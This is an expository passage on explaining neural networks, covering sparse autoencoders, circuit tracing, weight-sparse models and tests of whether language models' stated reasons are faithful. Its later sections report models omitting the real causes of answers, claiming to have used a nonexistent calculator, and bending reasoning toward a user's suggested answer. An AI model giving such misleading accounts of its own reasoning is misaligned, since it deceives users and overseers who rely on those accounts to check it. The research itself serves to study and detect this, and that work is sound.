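Another kind of hybrid uses networks only to recognise things and leaves the reasoning to a program. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that explains such systems by working backwards from the answer. It first finds a set of recognised items that is sufficient for the program's decision. A verifier then looks, only for the items in that set, for pixels that are sufficient for the network to recognise each one.

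Suppose a system has to decide whether the handwritten binary number 000 is greater than 101. The answer is no, and the first digits are enough to show it, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. So the method leaves out the other four digits before it analyzes any pixels.

Paul and colleagues also tested the method on a puzzle based on the video game Pac-Man. The system has to find the length of the shortest path from the player to a flag that avoids eight ghosts, using a picture of a five-by-five grid. A network classifies each square as empty, player, flag or ghost, and a program calculates the path. This hybrid got every test puzzle right, while a much larger network without a program got 89% right.

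To explain why the path is at least five steps long, one can remove the ghosts one at a time, putting back any whose removal shortens the path. The ghosts that remain are the explanation. A different question would need a different answer, since the free squares along the path explain why it is at most five steps long.

On average, the explanations named between four and five of the 25 squares. The verifier then needed 1,617 of the picture's 10,000 pixels to guarantee that the network would recognise those squares correctly. The whole process took about eight minutes. In another test, the system had to decide whether a string of ten handwritten digits fitted a pattern. The explanations named about three of the digits and 1,422 of the 7,840 pixels.

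The short list of squares depends on treating the program and the network separately. When the researchers applied SHAP to the whole hybrid as a single black box, the scores were spread over all 25 squares, and each explanation took almost 21 hours. For the large network without a program, SHAP marked about 70% of the pixels. This last comparison is not quite fair, because SHAP doesn't search for sufficient reasons, but the verifier would have taken too long to run on the large network.

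A person could easily read a list of four or five squares, but not one of 1,617 pixels. Someone who wants to know why the path is so long can stop at the ghosts, and needs the pixels only if they doubt that a square contains a ghost. This second step works much like MYCIN's HOW command. People also influenced which pixels were selected. The program tried to discard dark pixels and those near the edges first, because the researchers expected bright, central ones to matter, and they report that this improved the explanations.

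Whether the network names the items it recognises correctly also depends on the task. In the tests with digits, the network learned only from whether the system's final answer was right, without labels for individual digits. This works for comparing the size of numbers, because a network that swapped 0 and 1 would give wrong answers. But if the task were to decide whether two digits are the same, a network that swapped 0 and 1 would still give the right answers, while its explanations would name the wrong digits.

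The method needs inputs that the network can recognise independently of one another, and someone to write the program. The networks tested were also small, and the one for the puzzle had a single hidden layer of 128 units. A lender could use such a system to read ticked boxes on a scanned form and then apply its written rules, and the explanation of a refusal would list only the boxes that mattered. But if the lender wants a network to learn from past loans who is likely to repay, the judgement takes place inside the network, and there are no written rules to explain first.

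## Making the inside of a network sparse enough to summarise

When a network makes the judgement itself, a short account of its reasons has to come from inside the network. Reading the units one by one won't provide that account, because of superposition. Researchers have two main remedies. One leaves the network unchanged and translates its activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The other trains a new network in which most weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections.

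### Rewriting a layer as a few active features

The usual translation tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. Leaving out a constant, the rebuilt activations and the loss for one input are:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j$$

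Here x is the list of the layer's actual activations, d_j is the pattern for feature j, and z_j, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature activity. Training adjusts the patterns to minimise the average loss over many inputs. The number of features, m, is often 16 to 64 times the number of units.

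The lender's two-unit layer shows what the second part does. An applicant in arrears with a low income produces the activations −1 and 2, which are the sum of one arrears pattern (1 and 1) and one low-income pattern (−2 and 1). Adding two arrears patterns, two low-income patterns and one recent-move pattern (1 and −2) gives the same values. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is also the true one.

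The same penalty also makes the autoencoder leave out weak features. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the layer contains only the arrears pattern, at strength a. The loss is 2(a − z)² + 0.4z, which is lowest when z is a − 0.1, or zero if a is below 0.1. So the autoencoder slightly understates every feature it keeps, and whoever sets λ decides how weak a cause must be to be left out.

An autoencoder's features describe what a layer contains, but not how the layer computed it. A *transcoder* is meant to show how. As *DifFRACT* (2026) explains, an autoencoder rebuilds a layer's output from that same output, whereas a transcoder predicts the output from the layer's input. This lets researchers trace how one feature affects another across the layer. In six comparisons on an image generator, transcoders matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of autoencoders with the same number of active features.

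In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers based on this idea. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Its loss is:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

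For layer ℓ, y is the real output and ŷ is the prediction. The activity of feature i is a, W contains all of that feature's output patterns, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, this penalty is closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths.

The largest transcoder had 30 million features and imitated parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. On average, 235 features were active for each *token* (a word or part of a word), and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

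### From Dallas to Austin

The second paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to particular prompts. For example, it examines whether the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by recalling a memorised answer.

They built an *attribution graph*, which maps what influenced the output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens and *error nodes*, which stand for activity that the transcoder failed to rebuild. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength

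$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where a is how active feature s is and w is the weight between the two. This is the same arithmetic as the adding lender's. The links are this simple only because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed. These patterns determine which parts of the text the model copies information from.

The researchers looked at examples of text that activated each feature, labelled the features and grouped similar ones. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". The diagram also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

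To test the diagram, they changed the groups' activity in the model itself. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

Some of these tests are less demanding than they look, because the way the experimenters make the changes almost guarantees that inhibiting one feature will have the predicted effect on the features directly linked to it. There is no such guarantee for the model's final answer, so the answer "Sacramento" is the best evidence for the Texas step.

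Researchers can also use the tests to answer contrastive questions. If someone asks why the model output "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", the cause is Texas, and if they ask why it output a capital at all, the cause is the word "capital". The experiments support both answers.

### How much a pruned graph leaves out

Before anyone can label such a graph, a program has to shrink it, because even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The program ignores whether each link is positive or negative, then rescales the links so that those entering each node add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its links. If "Dallas" provided half of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provided 40% of the input to the answer, that path would have a strength of 0.2. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked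 ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the links in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%.

This pruning typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 links. Ameisen and colleagues report results at four pruning thresholds for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. The *completeness score* measures how much of the input to the most influential nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned ones.

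| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes account for most of the score, and the last 99 add only 0.04. But 27 nodes are far too many for an ordinary explanation, and they leave out about two fifths of the input that matters. One or two features would presumably score much lower. The simplified diagrams, such as the one for Dallas, have no published score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how complete these diagrams are because they often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as one that detects that a prompt is about maths.

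An explanation can be faithful even if its completeness is low. "Because Dallas is in Texas" leaves out nearly everything in the graph, but it names something that helped produce the answer. It would be false if someone presented it as the only route, because the graph also contains the shortcut. A faithful explanation of a large network can therefore name just one cause, provided that an experiment on the network confirms it and nobody presents it as the only one.

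Keeping more nodes wouldn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in the right order. When they disturbed the imitation and the model in the same way, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences grew in the layers after that.

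Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is subjective, and they don't report how many prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from the successes, and say that even these reveal only a small part of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. Nothing in the graph leads into them, so researchers can't trace causes back past them. In one test, the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusing.

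Fixed attention patterns hide other causes. When the model correctly chose option B in a question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had copied the letter from the right option, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

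Finally, the graphs normally include only active features, although a model can produce an output because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. As with the applicant and his brother, the researchers needed a contrasting case to find what was missing, so they compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

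### Whether a threshold picks the main causes

Ameisen and colleagues set their pruning thresholds by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to read, and they call the choice of thresholds "arbitrary". Whoever sets a threshold may also be choosing which causes count as the main ones.

The adding lender shows why this is only partly true. The applicant has four adverse facts, each linked directly to the refusal. With equal weights, each fact has 25% of the influence. At a threshold of 80%, the program keeps three facts (75%) and drops the fourth, because including it would take the total to 100%. The way the program sorts ties determines which fact it drops, just as the order of the ten rules did. If arrears have a weight of 3, they have 50% of the influence and the others have about 17% each. The program then keeps arrears and one other fact, again chosen by the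 tie-break.

So the ranking and the threshold determine which causes are kept and how many, but neither depends on what the applicant asked. For the debt adviser's client, a graph would give all three adverse facts the same influence, even though only the arrears distinguished him from his brother.

How a transcoder divides up the activity also affects which causes stand out. Suppose it represents arrears as three features with one point each. There are now six nodes with equal influence, the program keeps four, and arrears no longer stand out. Such splitting happens in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features.

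People fix this by grouping related features. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They also wrote the labels themselves, sometimes starting from automatic ones, because they found human labels more reliable. For the Dallas paper, Lindsey and colleagues tagged some nodes of interest in advance so that pruning would not remove them. Their views of what was interesting therefore shaped these explanations more directly than the threshold did.

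Labels can also be wrong. After looking at examples of text, the team thought one feature represented sums that end in 5. When they tested it on all additions of two numbers below 100, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few features have a domain that researchers can check so thoroughly. A feature's name is a hypothesis that someone forms after training, unlike a condition in a MYCIN rule, which got its meaning from the person who wrote it.

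The work is fairly quick once the transcoder exists. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method succeeds, an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing that understanding takes longer.

### Whether the features belong to the network

An explanation that names "Texas" is more convincing if the network itself uses a Texas feature than if the transcoder introduced one. Nobody knows a real network's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known patterns in a layer of 100 units. About 20 patterns were active at a time.

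When all the patterns were equally common, one of the four types of autoencoder found 99.9% of them. The other three accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the patterns, and one of them found only three out of 3,200. When some patterns were much rarer than others, as in real networks, the best type found 43% and the rest found 7–9%, even though all four accounted for 71% of the variation. Accounting for most of the variation is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right patterns.

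The features that the autoencoders found were almost all among the most common. This bias is a problem for selective explanations, because people tend to cite unusual causes. If one applicant in fifty is in arrears, an autoencoder might learn features for common facts but miss the arrears, which is what that applicant most needs to hear about.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on two real language models, and compared them with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed random or close to random. The partly random versions did almost as well:

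| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of interpreting the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding specific concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, "partly random" patterns can still learn a lot from training. In one version, training could turn each pattern away from its random starting direction as long as its cosine similarity with that direction stayed at 0.8 or more. A pattern can meet this condition and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature.

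The last row matters most for the Dallas example. If partly random features are equally good for changing a model's output, a successful swap from Texas to California shows that the activity the researchers changed was a cause of the answer, but not that the network's own units of calculation match their labelled features. The experiments used autoencoders, though, and cross-layer transcoders might do better or worse.

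Cross-layer transcoders also give specific reasons for doubt. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model whose workings are known, and shows that they could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. The direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" may be partly a product of the method, since this kind of distortion would look like them. Ameisen and colleagues had seen something similar with a prompt about Copenhagen. A separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other.

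Different training runs can also produce different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can behave similarly without learning the same features. Two autoencoders could therefore represent a network about equally well but give different candidates for the main causes of its decision.

One response is to use the network's own units instead of invented features. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's units can describe its activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features, and they trace causes through those units. Ameisen and colleagues had found units clearly worse than transcoder features on their own measures, so it is not settled which are better. One advantage of units is that the network certainly uses them, but a person still has to work out what they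 mean.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, extends the graphs to a model that handles both images and text. Human experts still derive the final explanation from the pruned graph.

### Training with most weights at zero

Even if few features are active, each may connect to millions of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead reduced the number of connections, using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Training tends to keep a concept in a few units, because spreading it over many would use up scarce connections.

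The researchers then looked for *circuits*, the parts of a model that perform a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as many units as it could, by fixing them at their average activation, while keeping the error below a set level. On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted code equally well.

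The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

This gives a good selective explanation without a long list of features. If someone asks why the model chose a double mark rather than a single one, only the second signal differs between the two cases. The first signal is also a cause, but both cases share it, just as flies and beetles share six legs.

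Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested in code. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and this correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than a plausible label would be. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

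These examples are favourable because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. Six components of the nesting circuit have 283 connections, and other parts that the simplified account omits have 1,217 more. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

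Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes its predictions worse. A larger model can recover some of that ability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), sparse models are still hard to scale and still need the extra computing power.

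### Small circuits can be wrong too

A small circuit may not be the one the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's calculations.

Fixing units at their averages can produce this kind of error, as the lender's backup unit, Q, shows. Q normally stays at 0 because the main unit, P, cancels its input. If one applicant in fifty is in arrears, P averages 0.02. When a program fixes P at that value, Q becomes 0.98 for anyone in arrears, and the two add up to exactly 1, just enough for a refusal. Q now produces every correct refusal, so the program could report a circuit that contains Q and not P, even though Q contributes nothing in normal use.

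Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit from the model, and performance fell sharply. This test would catch the mistake with Q, because removing Q changes nothing. But removing P also changes nothing, because Q takes over, so a correct circuit can fail the test too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

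Later research has studied individual weights rather than circuits for chosen tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses an automated system based on language models to study what weights do across all the training data. This could spare people much of the labelling, but they would still have to check that the labels are right.

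None of this directly explains a network that is already in use. To explain such a network, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to close with the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

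## Explanations that language models give in words

Extracting a short explanation from inside a network takes a lot of work, but a language model will write one on request. If a lender gives a language model an application letter and asks for a decision and the main reason for it, the model might reply that it would refuse the applicant because of the arrears. This neural network can give a single cause without a transcoder, a verifier or a knowledge base. If any plausible reason were good enough, the network could select a main cause at least as easily as MYCIN did. But the reason also has to be faithful, and the model may have refused because of something else.

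There is a general reason to doubt language models' explanations of their own answers, which is that the models learn to imitate the way people explain *human* decisions, as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out. That training favours explanations that resemble what a person would write, whether or not they match the calculation behind the model's answer.

### Changing one fact at a time

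The lender can test an explanation without looking inside the network. It changes one fact in the letter, runs the model again, and checks whether the decision changes and whether the original explanation mentioned that fact. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the lender has to run each version of the letter many times and compare frequencies.

Suppose the applicant is in arrears, has a low income and has recently moved. The numbers in this table are invented.

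| Fact removed from the letter | Refusals in 100 runs | Explanations of the original decision that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | – |
| Arrears | 75 | 90% |
| Low income | 60 | 60% |
| Recent move | 30 | 0% |

The arrears hardly affect the decision, although nine explanations in ten cite them. The recent move matters most, and no explanation mentions it.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this comparison into a score. They measure the effect of a fact by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the model's answers with and without the change, which is zero if the frequencies stay the same and grows as they move apart. For the recent move it is

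$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58,$$

compared with 0.10 for low income and 0.01 for the arrears. Faithfulness is the correlation between these effects and the rates at which explanations cite the facts. It would be 1 if the citations rose exactly in step with the effects. In this example it is about −0.98, which is nearly as bad as possible.

The test can underrate an explanation when a decision has more reasons than it needs. The lender that adds up points would still refuse the applicant with four adverse facts if any one of those facts were removed, so the test would give all four an effect of zero. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when facts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

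### Reasons that leave out what mattered

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues were among the first to document unfaithful explanations from language models. They gave models ambiguous questions about two people, along with weak evidence about each, such as what the person was doing. Some models answered on the basis of a stereotype but gave the evidence as their reason.

In an example based on that work, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender. In one explanation for the first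 version, it favoured the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, while in one for the second, it favoured the older candidate's experience. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that version.

For their main experiments, they used 30 questions from Turpin and colleagues' set and 30 medical licensing exam questions about patients. A second language model listed the facts in each question and wrote the altered versions. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version. The table gives the faithfulness scores, with 90% intervals in brackets.

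| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the three models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a low-income man at a bake sale asks for help with measurements while a rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help.

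Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes models cautious about questions that involve social identity. The model's stated reason, that the question is ambiguous, is true, but the question was just as ambiguous without the information about wealth. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain why the model declined to choose in one case and chose in the other.

The explanations for answers to medical questions had similar omissions. One question describes a 19-year-old with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asks how to manage her condition long term. Of all the facts, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. The explanations almost always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of further treatment (0.10), so a doctor using them to check the model's judgement would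 have looked at facts that had less influence on the answer.

### Models that reason before they answer

In their main experiments, Matton and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering. This written reasoning is called a *chain of thought*, and *reasoning models* are language models specially trained to solve problems this way. A model processes its own reasoning as it produces the answer, so the text can be a cause of the decision, even if it leaves out other causes. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes.

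Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a cue into multiple-choice questions and examined cases where it influenced the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In about two cases out of five, R1 still left out a known cause of its answer.

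How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer who tested only harmful hints would therefore trust the model's explanations far too much. The paper also describes research showing that a chain of thought can appear faithful and still omit key factors, which makes it hard to monitor.

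Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. A lender could ask whether applicant A is a safer borrower than applicant B, and then whether B is safer than A. If the model answers "yes" both times, first citing A's income and then B's long employment, something it didn't cite must have contributed to at least one of the answers. Reasoning models were more faithful overall, but not entirely faithful.

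### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph showed two parallel routes. One combined rough values, such as "about 40" and "about 60", to get a total of about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This correctly explains why the sum is 95, but nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a digit.

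Changing the inputs cannot easily expose this kind of mismatch. Both methods give 95 for 36 + 59 and 96 for 37 + 59. The mismatch matters when one method fails, because carrying digits works for numbers of any length, whereas a rough estimate may be too imprecise to combine with a last digit. Finding out which method a network uses requires looking inside it, but the graph describes a transcoder's imitation of the model rather than the model itself.

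Other models also seem to add in ways that nobody teaches. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a kind of helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. By contrast, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a model specifically for addition and verified its whole method in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. An explanation of that model could be checked in full only because the model does so little.

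Claude's explanations of its own arithmetic are sometimes accurate. In another test by the Anthropic team, it wrote that it had found the square root of 0.64 by finding the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it had. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have. When a user suggested an answer to a problem of this kind, it adjusted its reasoning steps to reach that answer. All three explanations were written as ordinary working, so a reader could not have told from the style which one was faithful.

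### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, provide the best evidence that language models can report what drives their decisions. They invented 100 characters who each repeatedly choose between two options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes. Each character gives every attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100 and picks the option o with the higher total:

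$$\text{total}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

The calculation is the same as the adding lender's, except that a weight can be negative. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to infer the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

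| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the weights the trained models used, and shows that common sense was not enough to guess those weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about choices by new characters, where the models relied on preferences they already had. For these choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

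These results rule out the view that a network's account of itself is always mere imitation, but the account can still contain a good deal of error. At a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. At 0.74, they account for about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues compare this with the best result for people, a correlation of about 0.80. They also acknowledge that the models may not be examining themselves, because learning to prefer high ceilings may also have taught them to report that preference.

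The results also conflict less with the hint experiments than they appear to. Plunkett and colleagues asked models about five named attributes, whereas a model in the hint experiments has to pick the planted hint out of everything in the prompt when it explains its answer. A model could therefore report a factor's weight quite accurately when asked about it and still leave that factor out of an explanation.

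In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025, revised February 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether removing it changed the answer of the language model Qwen3-8B. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. The copy got both right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, after the same training. Without training, Qwen3-8B got both right only 8.9% of the time, partly because it predicted a change in just 8.6% of cases, although removing the hint changed the answer in about half.

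The copy also did better than Llama at predicting the effects of changes to Qwen3-8B's internal activations (64.0% against 54.1%). Li and colleagues take such results as evidence that a model has *privileged access* to its own workings, that is, that it can learn to explain itself better than another model can. However, the closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well at describing Llama-3.1-8B's features as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B did. The advantage may therefore come from similar internal representations rather than from a model explaining itself.

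In these tests the question names the hint, so the trained copy only checks a cause that someone already suspects. A lender could check a suspected fact more reliably by removing it and running the model again. The trained copy is more useful for internal features, which are too numerous to test one by one. Li and colleagues advise checking reports from such copies against experiments on the model when the stakes are high.

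### A second model as the selector

A language model can also explain another network's decision. An attribution method scores the inputs, and the language model selects which scores to mention, so each carries out one of Miller's two steps.

Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), tested language-model explanations of a network that predicts from the first five weeks of an online course whether a student will pass. The network uses 45 features of the student's behaviour, such as how regularly they study. Three attribution methods scored the features, and a language model wrote a report based on the scores, the student's data and the course content. Its instructions followed one of eight approaches. Seven were based on theories of explanation, including abnormality and contrast, and the eighth consisted only of an instruction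 to reason step by step. Given a second prompt, the model then shortened the report into advice for the student.

Swamy used a list of yes-or-no questions to measure how well the reports followed the instructions. Three experts answered the questions for 315 reports. GPT-4o answered them for the rest, after its answers matched the experts' about 95% of the time in a trial. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for reports based on LIME, a common attribution method.

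| Instructions | Followed the theory | Relied only on the attribution results |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, after rephrasing the question | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Necessity and robustness | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| Statistical relevance | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| Relevance to the listener | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| Abnormal conditions | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| Contrast, basic version | 88.4% | 45.0% |
| Smallest set of causes that would reverse the prediction | 88.0% | 92.2% |
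| Step-by-step reasoning only | 67.5% | 95.6% |

The number of questions differed between theories, so small differences in the middle column mean little. The thesis reports no significant differences between theories overall. But each figure is based on about 900 reports, and the gap between 45.0% and 98.5% in the last column is far too large to be chance. With the basic contrast instructions, more than half the reports used information other than the attribution results and the student's data, even though the prompt told the model to use only those. Most of these reports still followed the theory. A report can therefore answer "why fail rather than pass?" in the right form without relying only on the scores it was supposed to select from.

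Swamy then showed some of the explanations to 114 university students and told them to treat these as feedback on their own courses. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same system, reports that the students preferred the theory-based explanations 89.5% of the time. Each choice offered three of these and one standard explanation, so students choosing at random would have picked a theory-based one 75% of the time. The preference is therefore real, but weaker than 89.5% suggests. In the thesis, ratings of the theory-based explanations did not differ significantly between theories, so the students may have valued clear text and advice more than any particular way of selecting causes.

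Swamy also had the students choose an action, such as studying more regularly, based on the explanation they preferred. She raised the corresponding features in simulated students' data and ran a network on the changed data. The average predicted performance rose by between 13.5% and 20.7%, depending on the attribution method. This is some evidence that the explanations identified features that affect the network's predictions. It doesn't show that real students would do better, because regular study may be correlated with passing without causing it.

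### When good writing hides a bad choice

Neither the instruction scores nor the students' preferences measure whether the selected causes produced the prediction. The attribution scores the language model receives may already be wrong. In an earlier chapter, Swamy found that attribution methods systematically disagreed about the same students and networks. A language model given only one method's scores would turn them into a confidently worded paragraph that doesn't mention the disagreement.

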